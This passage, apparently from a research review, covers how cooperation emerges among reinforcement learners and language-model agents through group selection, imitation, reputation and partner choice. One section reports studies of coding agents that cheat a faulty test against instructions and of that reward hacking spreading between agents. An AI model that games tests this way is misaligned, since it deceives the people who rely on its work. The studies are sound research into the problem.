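Wang and colleagues note that their method differs from standard group selection, in which lower-level units belong to a higher-level unit that succeeds or fails as a whole. In their method, policies constantly switch between reward networks, and nothing copies a group of five together. The researchers compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread independently of the people who follow it.

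Selection can still favour selfish policies, because the procedure copies policies by individual score. It selects their learning rates the same way, so in principle it could favour policies that respond less to the shared reward. This did not prevent cooperation in these experiments, but the agents had perfect information about one another's rewards, and the researchers did not test what happens when a newcomer has a selfish reward function.

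### Repeated play combined with group competition

Research on human evolution suggests that competition between groups supports cooperation best when combined with repeated play. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) simulated groups of 24 people who took turns sending each other resources, which doubled on arrival. Each strategy set how much a person sent first and how they responded to their partner's latest transfer.

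Repeated play alone did not sustain cooperation. Strategies that started generously and gave back more than they received often spread at first. Once everyone was transferring the maximum, a strategy's response to low transfers no longer affected its payoff, so that response drifted at random. Eventually, a small drift allowed the spread of strategies that answered low transfers with higher ones but high transfers with lower ones. These were then replaced by strategies that always returned less than they received. Even 1,000 rounds per pair made little difference. Learning agents drift away from Tit-for-Tat in a similar way.

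Competition between groups also failed to support cooperation in most of the simulations without repeated play. It worked only when migration was relatively low, small advantages in resources reliably decided which group won, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until it competed. Otherwise the groups soon became too similar, or the cooperative ones did not win often enough.

The two mechanisms were super-additive, meaning that together they produced much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Differences between groups made up only about 4–7% of the total variation, far below the one third that the one-shot example above required. Such small differences were enough because repeated play had already made cooperation an equilibrium, so competition between groups only had to protect it from drift.

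However, dividing a population into groups helps reciprocity only in some cases. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* kept the population at 120 and varied the number of groups. Smaller groups raised cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was 1.5, lowered it when the benefit was 3, and had no effect when the benefit was 6.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested the idea with three small open models. In each tournament, six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under neutral action names. The tournament took one of three forms:

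- Repeated play only: everyone played everyone else, and the prompt told each agent to get the highest personal score.
- Group competition only: two teams of three played against each other, with the goal of the highest team score.
- Both: everyone played everyone else, including teammates, and the prompt asked for the highest personal and team scores.

The table gives the share of cooperative moves, with the share in the first round against an unidentified opponent in brackets:

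| Model | Repeated play only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14B | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when the tournament combined both elements. Cogito did not follow this pattern, and it also scored lowest on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

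These results fit the human theory, but they do not show that selection between groups made the models cooperative, because the models' weights were fixed and the winning team was not copied. The instructions can explain much of the pattern. When two teammates play, their team gains 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects, and 2 if both defect. An agent that follows an instruction to raise the team's score should therefore cooperate with teammates, just as it would under a shared reward. The competition-only tournament had no matches between teammates. The combined tournament had 6 out of 15, and Tonini and Galke found that these accounted for most of the extra cooperation.

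The first-round result is more interesting, because the prompt hid the opponent's team. But the combined tournament was the only one in which an unidentified opponent could be a teammate, and this gave agents another reason to cooperate. The researchers ran five tournaments per condition, and for both Qwen3 and Phi-4, the uncertainty ranges for first-round cooperation in the combined condition overlapped with those in the other conditions. They also ran no tournament that left out both elements, so the experiment could not measure whether the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects.

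### Cooperation inside the group and hostility outside it

In the combined model of Efferson and colleagues, agents evolved to cooperate only within their own group. With outsiders, they began with low transfers and returned less than they received. The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment in Papua New Guinea, where members of two groups were generous to their own group and much less so to the other. This is a lack of cooperation rather than an attempt to do harm. In the model, it arose partly because dealings with outsiders had little effect on success, so selection on behaviour towards outsiders was weak.

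Other models do produce hostility. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes an influential one by Choi and Bowles, in which agents vary independently in whether they make sacrifices for their own group and whether they provoke conflict with other groups. According to *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, a field study in Northern Ireland, the two traits evolve together in such models because altruistic groups are better at winning conflicts.

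A training procedure could create the same incentive by ranking groups that interact with each other. Suppose only two groups compete and training copies the one with the higher total. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that cooperates with a member of the other group loses 1 point and gives the rival group 3, so its own group loses 4 points relative to the rival. If the agent could instead give up 1 point to make the rival lose 3, its group would gain 2 points relative to the rival. Selection would then favour harming the rival, even though this lowers the two groups' combined total. With many groups, harming a single rival improves a group's rank much less.

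This incentive disappears if the groups never meet, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where each group played its own episode. Studies of people suggest that comparison between groups can increase cooperation without conflict. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, found that people contributed more to a public good when they could compare their group with an independent one. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, competition between groups raised average earnings as well as cooperation.

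Dividing a population into many small groups makes it easier for cooperation to spread under Traulsen and Nowak's condition, but may also keep it from extending to outsiders. *The evolution of universal cooperation* reports simulations in which populations with many small groups sustained cooperation within groups at lower benefits, but agents in larger groups were more likely to cooperate with members of other groups.

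Cooperation between groups can survive if each group competes mainly with its neighbours. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, arranged groups of about 100 agents in a ring. Agents played a dilemma within each group, and neighbouring groups played one against each other, so defection had an advantage at both levels. Random splitting kept creating new differences between groups. Cooperation persisted when success relative to nearby groups decided which groups split or disappeared. Selecting the best or worst groups from the whole ring mattered much less and did not maintain cooperation without local selection.

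## Imitation and group size in populations of language models

A population of language models can become less cooperative even if no model's weights change. A user who sees that another user's assistant earns more may switch to its model or instructions, and an agent that reads a teammate's successful work may copy it. Selection then acts on combinations of model and prompt. Users mostly compare individual results, so this kind of copying can favour defectors, just as copying the highest scorers within a group can.

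### How the chance of copying rises with the payoff gap

Many simulations use a rule that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed for populations of any size. An agent with payoff π looks at one randomly chosen agent with payoff π′. It copies that agent with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))).

The number β is the selection strength. At β = 0, the agent copies half the time whatever the payoffs, so the population changes only by chance, a process known as random drift. At a very high β, the agent always copies a more successful agent and never a less successful one. In between, the chance of copying depends on the gap:

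| The other agent earns | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 less | 44% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.1 more | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 1 more | 56% | 73% | 98% |

Small differences add up as copying continues. Suppose 20 agents, half of them cooperators, all play the donation game with one another, with b = 3 and c = 1. A defector earns 1.16 more per game than a cooperator, whatever the mix. Under the formula from Traulsen and colleagues, the chance that cooperators eventually take over is 47% at β = 0.01, 24% at β = 0.1 and about 1 in 100,000 at β = 1.

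In this rule, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so values of β are comparable only if the payoffs use the same units. The units can also change how language models play. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number. This leaves the incentives unchanged, but the cooperation rates of five commercial models shifted, often in opposite directions.

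### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 512 simulated users. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. For each game, each model had already written 512 strategies per attitude and turned them into code. A strategy could react to how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not to who they were.

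The users played one of three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- **Public goods:** The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally. A player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 point.
- **Collective risk:** Everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. A player who doesn't contribute again keeps 1 point.
- **Common resource:** Players harvest a shared stock, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. The stock recovers fully if everyone cooperates and disappears for good if everyone defects when it is full.

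In each generation, every user played at least four games in random groups. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and might adopt that user's model and attitude under the copying rule. A user who switched received a new strategy from the matching set, since users can see which assistant a peer has but usually not the strategy it runs. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The researchers ran 2,000 generations, repeated each simulation 100 times and averaged the results over the last 100 generations.

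The table shows welfare on a scale from the lowest possible total payoff (0%) to the highest (100%), and the share of users with the Collective attitude. The main simulations used β = 1.

| Game | Group size | Welfare at β = 0.25 / 1 / 4 | Collective users at β = 0.25 / 1 / 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 71% / 65% / 49% | 53% / 40% / 18% |
| Public goods | 64 | 19% / 4% / 1% | 23% / 11% / 4% |
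| Collective risk | 4 | 67% / 57% / 56% | 26% / 18% / 24% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 26% / 23% / 24% | 24% / 9% / 3% |
| Common resource | 4 | 83% / 91% / 94% | 61% / 56% / 12% |
| Common resource | 64 | 24% / 15% / 8% | 36% / 19% / 6% |

Groups of 64 did much worse in every game and at every selection strength. The simulations rescaled payoffs to between 0 and 1, so at β = 1 even the largest possible payoff gap gave only a 73% chance of copying. This fairly weak selection was enough to bring large groups close to the worst outcome in the public goods game.

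#### Why the small groups did better

Willis and colleagues say that group selection probably explains why many Collective users remained in the public goods and common resource games. Groups made up entirely of Collective users may earn enough to spread the attitude. If half of all users are Collective, a Collective user in a group of four will have only Collective partners one time in eight, while in a group of 64 this almost never happens.

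This explanation also requires that strategies react to others, because random grouping alone does not favour unconditional contributors. Collective strategies can do better on average only if they keep cooperating with one another and stop cooperating when too many others defect.

Group size also changed the incentives, so the experiment did not isolate group selection. A contributor to the public good gets back half a point in a group of four but 1/32 of a point in a group of 64. Even on the rescaled payoffs, a player who switches from contributing to defecting therefore gains about a third more in the bigger group. In the common resource game, a single defector reduces the next round's full stock by 16% in a group of four and by 0.8% in a group of 64. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could multiply contributions by 32 in the larger public goods groups, so that contributors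 again get back half a point.

Random changes alone would keep the share of Collective users at 50%, so at β = 1 selection worked against the Collective attitude in small public goods groups and favoured it only slightly in the common resource game. In that game, selection acted mainly on the choice of model, and 84% of users ended up with Gemini. At β = 4, 87% of users had Gemini with the Selfish attitude, yet welfare rose to 94%, because Gemini's Selfish strategies preserve the resource well in small groups. Welfare therefore depended on the strategies a model produced from its instructions as well as on which instructions spread.

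### When an agent's rivals are all in its own group

Larger populations do not always favour defectors. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept groups at six players and varied the size of the population they were drawn from. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p.

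The researchers measured five models' payoffs in pure and mixed groups, then used those payoffs to simulate copying. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. It typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which often made the group miss the target. At p = 0.9, groups chosen by selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 at moderate and high risk, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share.

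When the whole population is one group, a failure that hurts everyone equally does not change which agents earn more. This is also true of the donation game. In a population of N agents, a defector earns c + b/(N − 1) more per game than a cooperator. The second term is there because a cooperator helps only its rivals. With b = 3 and c = 1, the gap is 1.6 in a population of 6 and 1.1 in a population of 30.

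These results are compatible with the simulations with 512 users, where the population size stayed the same and the groups grew. A developer who copies the best agent from a single small group therefore rewards harm to the others in it. Comparing agents across many small groups avoids much of this problem. But the ranking of the models was fragile, since Huynh and colleagues found that the winner could change under weak selection or if they removed one of the five.

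They also cite *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026), which directly compares individual and group selection. Prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while those that evolved under group selection stayed prosocial.

### Long games between pairs

Cooperation does better when agents meet in pairs and can retaliate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tested this with the Moran process, which changes a population one agent at a time:

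1. Every agent plays every other agent, and the procedure adds up each agent's payoffs.
2. The procedure picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff.
3. The copy replaces an agent picked uniformly at random.

These steps repeat until all agents are the same type. If payoffs made no difference, a type's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. At low selection strength, the process behaves like the copying rule above.

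In the original experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote strategies in response to three styles of prompt, which gave twelve sets of strategies. The populations had 12 agents, and each simulation ran 500 times.

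The table shows how often aggressive agents took over, as a range across the twelve sets. In the last column, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake.

| Starting mix | Expected by chance | Without mistakes | With mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without mistakes, selection worked against aggression in every set, even when most agents started out aggressive. The payoffs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plainest prompt show why. When an aggressive agent played a cooperative one, both earned about 1.9 per round, but two cooperative agents earned 3.0 each and two aggressive agents only 1.0 each. Assuming neutral agents earned about as much as cooperative ones, the next agent copied in the evenly mixed population was therefore aggressive about 24% of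 the time instead of 33%.

When simulations began from the even starting mix, mistakes made aggressive takeovers more common in all twelve sets, probably because retaliation after an accidental defection interrupts cooperation that would otherwise have continued. The results depend on a fixed library of 25 strategies per attitude, and no new strategies could appear during a simulation.

Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the copying rule or the size of the population might explain why cooperation did better here than in the simulations with 512 users. The number of players in each game is at least as plausible an explanation. Retaliation in a pair hurts only the defector, but in an anonymous group of 64, an agent that stops cooperating also hurts everyone who is still cooperating.

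### Telling selection from drift and biased rewriting

In the experiments so far, agents copied existing setups or chose from fixed sets. When a language model writes a new prompt based on an old one, the rewriting can itself change how the population behaves. A rise in cooperation may then come from the rewriting rather than from cooperators earning more.

This problem affects an earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents started with 10 units each and took turns giving to one another, with the recipient getting twice what the donor gave. Donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been. After each game, the six richest agents survived into the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice, then wrote their own strategies. Each model was tested in five runs of ten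 generations.

Average final resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. Outcomes also varied between runs of the same model, and Claude failed to build up cooperation in two of its five runs. In those two, agents gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 50–54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish one.

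Letting donors spend resources to punish a recipient raised the average resources of Claude agents. It substantially lowered the average for Gemini agents, because they punished in 14% of encounters.

In six generations of Claude's most successful run, survivors had been more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run. This suggests some selection for generosity. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that such a bias in how new agents rewrite the advice could explain part of the difference between models.

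A neutral condition, in which agents are still replaced and prompts rewritten but survival doesn't depend on success, can measure this bias. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included one in a study of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token, or piece of text, they produced. Bankrupt agents left, and for each newcomer a model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In the neutral condition, two random agents left each round, and the newcomers' prompts came from randomly chosen agents. Each condition ran ten times for 25 rounds.

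| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. This was about half the rise in the market that rewarded accuracy. The neutral rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it may have been chance, but it could also reflect a tendency to write more elaborate prompts. Without the neutral condition, the researchers might have credited selection with the entire rise in the market that rewarded accuracy. Token use in the first market was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition, so they could not attribute the higher use to selection.

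Random replacement in the neutral condition also eliminated most of the lines descended from the original prompts, leaving an average of 6.7 out of 20. The disappearance of a cooperative line is therefore weak evidence that selection removed it. One could apply this control to Vallinder and Hughes's experiment by choosing survivors at random while still presenting their strategies to new agents as the best.

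In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed even though the market put no price on it, because agents that wrote less also calculated less reliably. Cooperation could disappear in the same way if it takes more reasoning than defection, although this experiment did not test cooperation.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also copy one another directly, without anyone replacing them or rewriting their prompts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

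Cheating a grader differs from defecting on a partner, because defection harms the partner, who can respond by withholding cooperation. Here, an agent that cheated took nothing from the other agents, and all of them could pass by copying the cheat. The harm would fall on whoever relied on the code. These experiments therefore show how a forbidden behaviour spreads through shared work, but not that defection in a social dilemma would spread as easily.

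In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, often labelled as accepted or rejected. The table combines results from several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

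The label acted somewhat like a payoff, since agents copied an accepted cheat far more often than a rejected one. But payoff-based imitation cannot fully explain why a third of agents copied a cheat after the reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a working method that they would otherwise have had to invent. A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 agents to cheat without any example.

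Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters at 12%. In smaller teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

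The effect on later tasks depended on what agents carried over. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that received only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Models may rank differently in other settings, since Vaid notes that in another study Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

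In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to elicit and amplify cheating in four open-weight models. Even agents based on small models then induced cheating in stronger closed models. A single badly trained agent can therefore affect teammates whose weights never changed. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if developers later trained models on the shared work.

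## Reputation and choice of partner

If partners change every round, an agent that suffers a defection may never get a chance to retaliate. Reputation can replace a lasting partnership, because the next partner sees how an agent treated earlier partners and responds to that record. This mechanism is called indirect reciprocity. If agents can also choose their partners, an agent with a bad record may get fewer games as well as less cooperation.

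### How much a good record is worth

Geng and colleagues model a population whose members play the donation game with changing partners. Each agent has a good or bad reputation, which its partner sees with probability q and otherwise assumes is good. Under image scoring, the simplest rule for judging conduct, an agent is good if it cooperated in its last game and bad if it defected. A discriminator cooperates with partners that appear good and defects against those that appear bad.

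Suppose that everyone else is a discriminator and an agent meets a good partner. Cooperating costs the agent c now. If the next partner sees the agent's record, it cooperates after a good record and defects after a bad one, so the good record is worth b. If the next partner doesn't see the record, it cooperates either way. The expected benefit one round later is therefore qb, or γqb after discounting. The agent's next action then overwrites the record, so there are no later effects. Cooperating is better if γqb > c, or

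γq > c/b.

With γ = 0.9 and c/b = 1/3, q must exceed 0.37. At q = 0.3, an agent that gives up 1 gets back only 0.81 on average. The condition is the Grim Trigger threshold with γ replaced by γq, so a record that few partners see has the same effect as a short horizon.

### Punishment that looks like selfishness

This result depends on a restriction in the simulation, where agents always defected against bad partners and learned only how to treat good ones. Agents that could choose freely would not keep to this strategy. Image scoring gives an agent a good record for cooperating with anyone, so an agent gives up c and gains γqb whether its partner is good or bad. Cooperating with bad partners is therefore worthwhile whenever cooperating with good ones is. With b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and q = 1, an agent that punishes a bad partner saves 1 but loses 2.7. Learners would drift towards unconditional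 cooperation, as they do from Tit-for-Tat, and defectors would then go unpunished.

Image scoring is based only on whether an agent cooperated or defected, so an agent that defects to punish a defector gets the same bad record as one that exploits a cooperator. Tewolde and colleagues describe agents that avoid the losses from punishing as second-order free riders. First-order free riders are those that don't cooperate. An agent that always cooperates is a second-order free rider because it relies on others to punish defectors.

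Other norms also consider the partner's reputation. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, compare four norms that differ only in how they judge conduct towards bad partners:

| The agent | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a good partner | Good | Good | Good | Good |
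| Defects against a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperates with a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Defects against a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, an agent that punishes a bad partner by defecting saves c and keeps its good reputation, so punishing is the better action. Both norms belong to the "leading eight", which Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in 2006. Under all eight, cooperating with a good partner earns an agent a good reputation, defecting against one earns it a bad reputation, and a good agent can defect against a bad partner without losing its good reputation. Geng and colleagues find that all eight can sustain cooperation among learners if γ > c/b and partners almost always see reputations. In their simulations, agents that started by defecting could learn the cooperative strategy for each norm.

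### Learning under a fixed norm

In these models, the designer sets the rule for assigning reputations, and agents learn how to act on them. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results from a population of 500 Q-learners that play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with random partners. A central system judges every action under a fixed norm, and both players see each other's reputation, so the agents never disagree about who has a good reputation.

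The population learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, but collapsed into mutual defection under image scoring and shunning. The failure of image scoring fits the calculation above, since these agents could choose how to treat bad partners. Under shunning, an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so bad reputations spread.

Even a suitable norm did not guarantee cooperation. Discriminators and defectors competed at first, and the population moved quickly to cooperation only once there were enough discriminators. Stern judging needed fewer discriminators than simple standing. The learning algorithm also mattered, because agents had to discover the long-term value of a good reputation before defectors took over. Chiva Gil found that randomness in the updates helped, as did learning rates that depended on how often an agent encountered each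 situation.

### Learning how to judge

Agents can also learn the norm they use to judge each other. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2). In the experiments, 400 agents were placed on a square grid, and each played with its four neighbours. Every agent had one policy for playing the game and another for scoring its neighbours' conduct from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation was a running average of the scores its neighbours gave it. No central system assigned reputations, and agents saw only the reputations of nearby agents.

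The reputation also changed the agent's training reward to

[β + (1 − β)P] × payoff.

With β = 0.5, for example, an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps half of every payoff and one with a reputation of 1 keeps all of it. The scoring policy learns through a form of opponent shaping, in which its update accounts for how the scores will change the neighbours' behaviour. A small penalty discourages agents from scoring a neighbour differently from others who score it.

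The researchers compared LR2 with two simpler methods. These are the final cooperation rates in two prisoner's dilemmas, both of which are equivalent to donation games:

| Training | c/b = 0.09 | c/b = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see only past actions | 0% | 0% |
| Agents see reputations, but rewards are unchanged | 95% | 0% |
| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

Seeing each other's reputations was enough for agents to cooperate when cooperating reduced their own payoff very little. In the harder dilemma, they cooperated only when reputation also changed their rewards. LR2 therefore works partly by changing what agents are trained to maximise, as a shared reward does. A newcomer trained only on its own payoff would have less incentive to keep a good reputation with its neighbours.

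Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the LR2 reward has a flaw, because it scales losses as well as gains. An agent that cooperates with a defector has a payoff of −c, and with β = 0.5 its reward is −c if its reputation is 1 but only −c/2 if its reputation is 0. Agents with good reputations therefore lose the most reward when exploited, which discourages cooperation early in training, when many agents still defect.

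COOPER, by contrast, does not change the game's rewards. Each of the ten agents keeps its own assessment of every other agent and shares these assessments with its neighbours in a social network. The agents play with random partners from the whole population. One part of each agent's neural network combines the neighbours' opinions, another updates the assessment of a partner based on their last two games, and a third chooses the action. All three learn from the game's payoffs, with additional terms that encourage exploration and some agreement between neighbours. The designers neither specify what counts as good conduct nor reward agents for having a good reputation.

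COOPER agents learned to cooperate with each other in donation games, even when the donor gave up as much as 0.6 times what the recipient gained. Cooperation was highest in networks where a few agents had many links, and lowest when every agent was linked to every other. Removing gossip reduced cooperation, and removing the agents' own judgements of their partners prevented it entirely. In a more complex coin-collecting game, COOPER improved only moderately on other methods.

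The norms that emerged were unlike the leading eight. In fully connected networks, agents tended to alternate between cooperating with a partner and defecting against it. Such agents would probably still cooperate sometimes with a newcomer that always defects. High cooperation in self-play is therefore weak evidence that a learned norm would resist invasion.

COOPER adapted well to other populations. In one test, Song and colleagues placed a single COOPER agent among agents that defected by default but cooperated with anyone whose reputation was high enough. It learned to cooperate and improved the others' reputations, and they then started cooperating with each other too. In a mixed population, however, COOPER cooperated slightly less with agents that cooperated unconditionally.

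### When agents disagree about who is good

The best norm may depend on whether all agents have the same information. Under stern judging, if an agent defects to punish a partner it considers bad, an observer who considers that partner good will see the defection as unjustified and give the punisher a bad reputation. One disagreement can therefore lead to others. Image scoring avoids this because everyone who sees an action judges it the same way.

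Pires and colleagues modelled a population of 100 individuals who copy successful strategies, with b five times c. When everyone shared the same reputations, cooperation averaged about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. When individuals held private opinions, cooperation almost disappeared under a norm close to stern judging but remained moderate under one close to image scoring.

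They also asked 21 language models to judge the people in 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing to help them. Most also approved of helping bad people, but they disagreed on whether refusing to help them was acceptable. Their norms therefore fell between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, which is the best norm for a central reputation system but one of the worst when agents form private opinions.

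Instructions could change these norms. When the researchers asked four models to judge in a way that maximises cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. This shift would help in a system with private opinions, but could lower cooperation in one with shared reputations.

### Reputation among language-model agents

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested RepuNet, a system that combines reputation, gossip and choice of partner, on 20 agents based on GPT-4o mini. They did not train the model. After each encounter, they prompted each agent to describe and score its partner's reputation and its own, decide whether to gossip, and choose whether to stay connected to that partner.

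The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, or traded as investors and trustees. Some agents had instructions to care about the group and others to pursue their own interests. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
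| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added very little, perhaps because the agents' own experience of each other was enough in a population of 20. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, which also made it less useful as a warning about defectors.

The prompts themselves may explain part of the improvement. Having to write about its own reputation reminds an agent that others are judging it, which could encourage cooperation even if nobody acted on the reputations. One could test this by having agents write the same descriptions but hiding them when agents later decide whom to trust.

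### Choosing partners

In the experiments on selection between groups by Wang and colleagues, the training procedure matched agents by cooperativeness, but agents can also choose their own partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi trained Q-learners to choose partners for a prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 4 and the other player 0. In each round, every agent saw what the others had done in their last game and chose a partner, who could not refuse.

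Each agent learned only from its own payoffs. With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they went through four phases:

1. At first, agents had not learned whom to choose, so cooperating brought no future benefit and nearly everyone defected.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, agents had become better at finding cooperators, but mostly in order to exploit them.
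3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents learned to defect against partners with a record of defection. Exploitation declined, and mutual cooperation became more common.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played a form of Tit-for-Tat based on their partner's last game with anyone.

Partner choice changes the incentives because popular agents play more games. An agent that nobody chooses plays only the game in which it picks the partner. Since no game in this experiment gives a negative reward, and mutual cooperation gives a reward of 3, an agent with a cooperative record can gain many additional rewards.

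Punishment causes the same problem here as under image scoring. An agent that retaliated against a defector had a defection on its own record, so others were less likely to choose it in the next round. During the third phase, unconditional cooperators earned the most, since they had no defections on their records and still benefited from others' retaliation. Retaliation nevertheless spread, probably because defecting against a defector immediately yields 1, while cooperating yields nothing.

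### How much agents need to see

The agents in that experiment could see everyone's latest action. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 agents that had to rely on their own experience. Fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose to just over 40% when the chosen agent also used each game to improve its own choice of partners.

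Adding one random observer to each game raised mutual cooperation to over 90%. Each agent then watched an average of one additional game per round. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer brought it back above 90%.

The observers mattered because they gave agents alternative partners. Agents that relied on their own experience chose an average of only 1.5 different partners per episode, so they had few others to turn to when a familiar partner began to defect. With observers, they chose 4.3. Retaliating agents also played more games, which helped them survive and discourage defectors.

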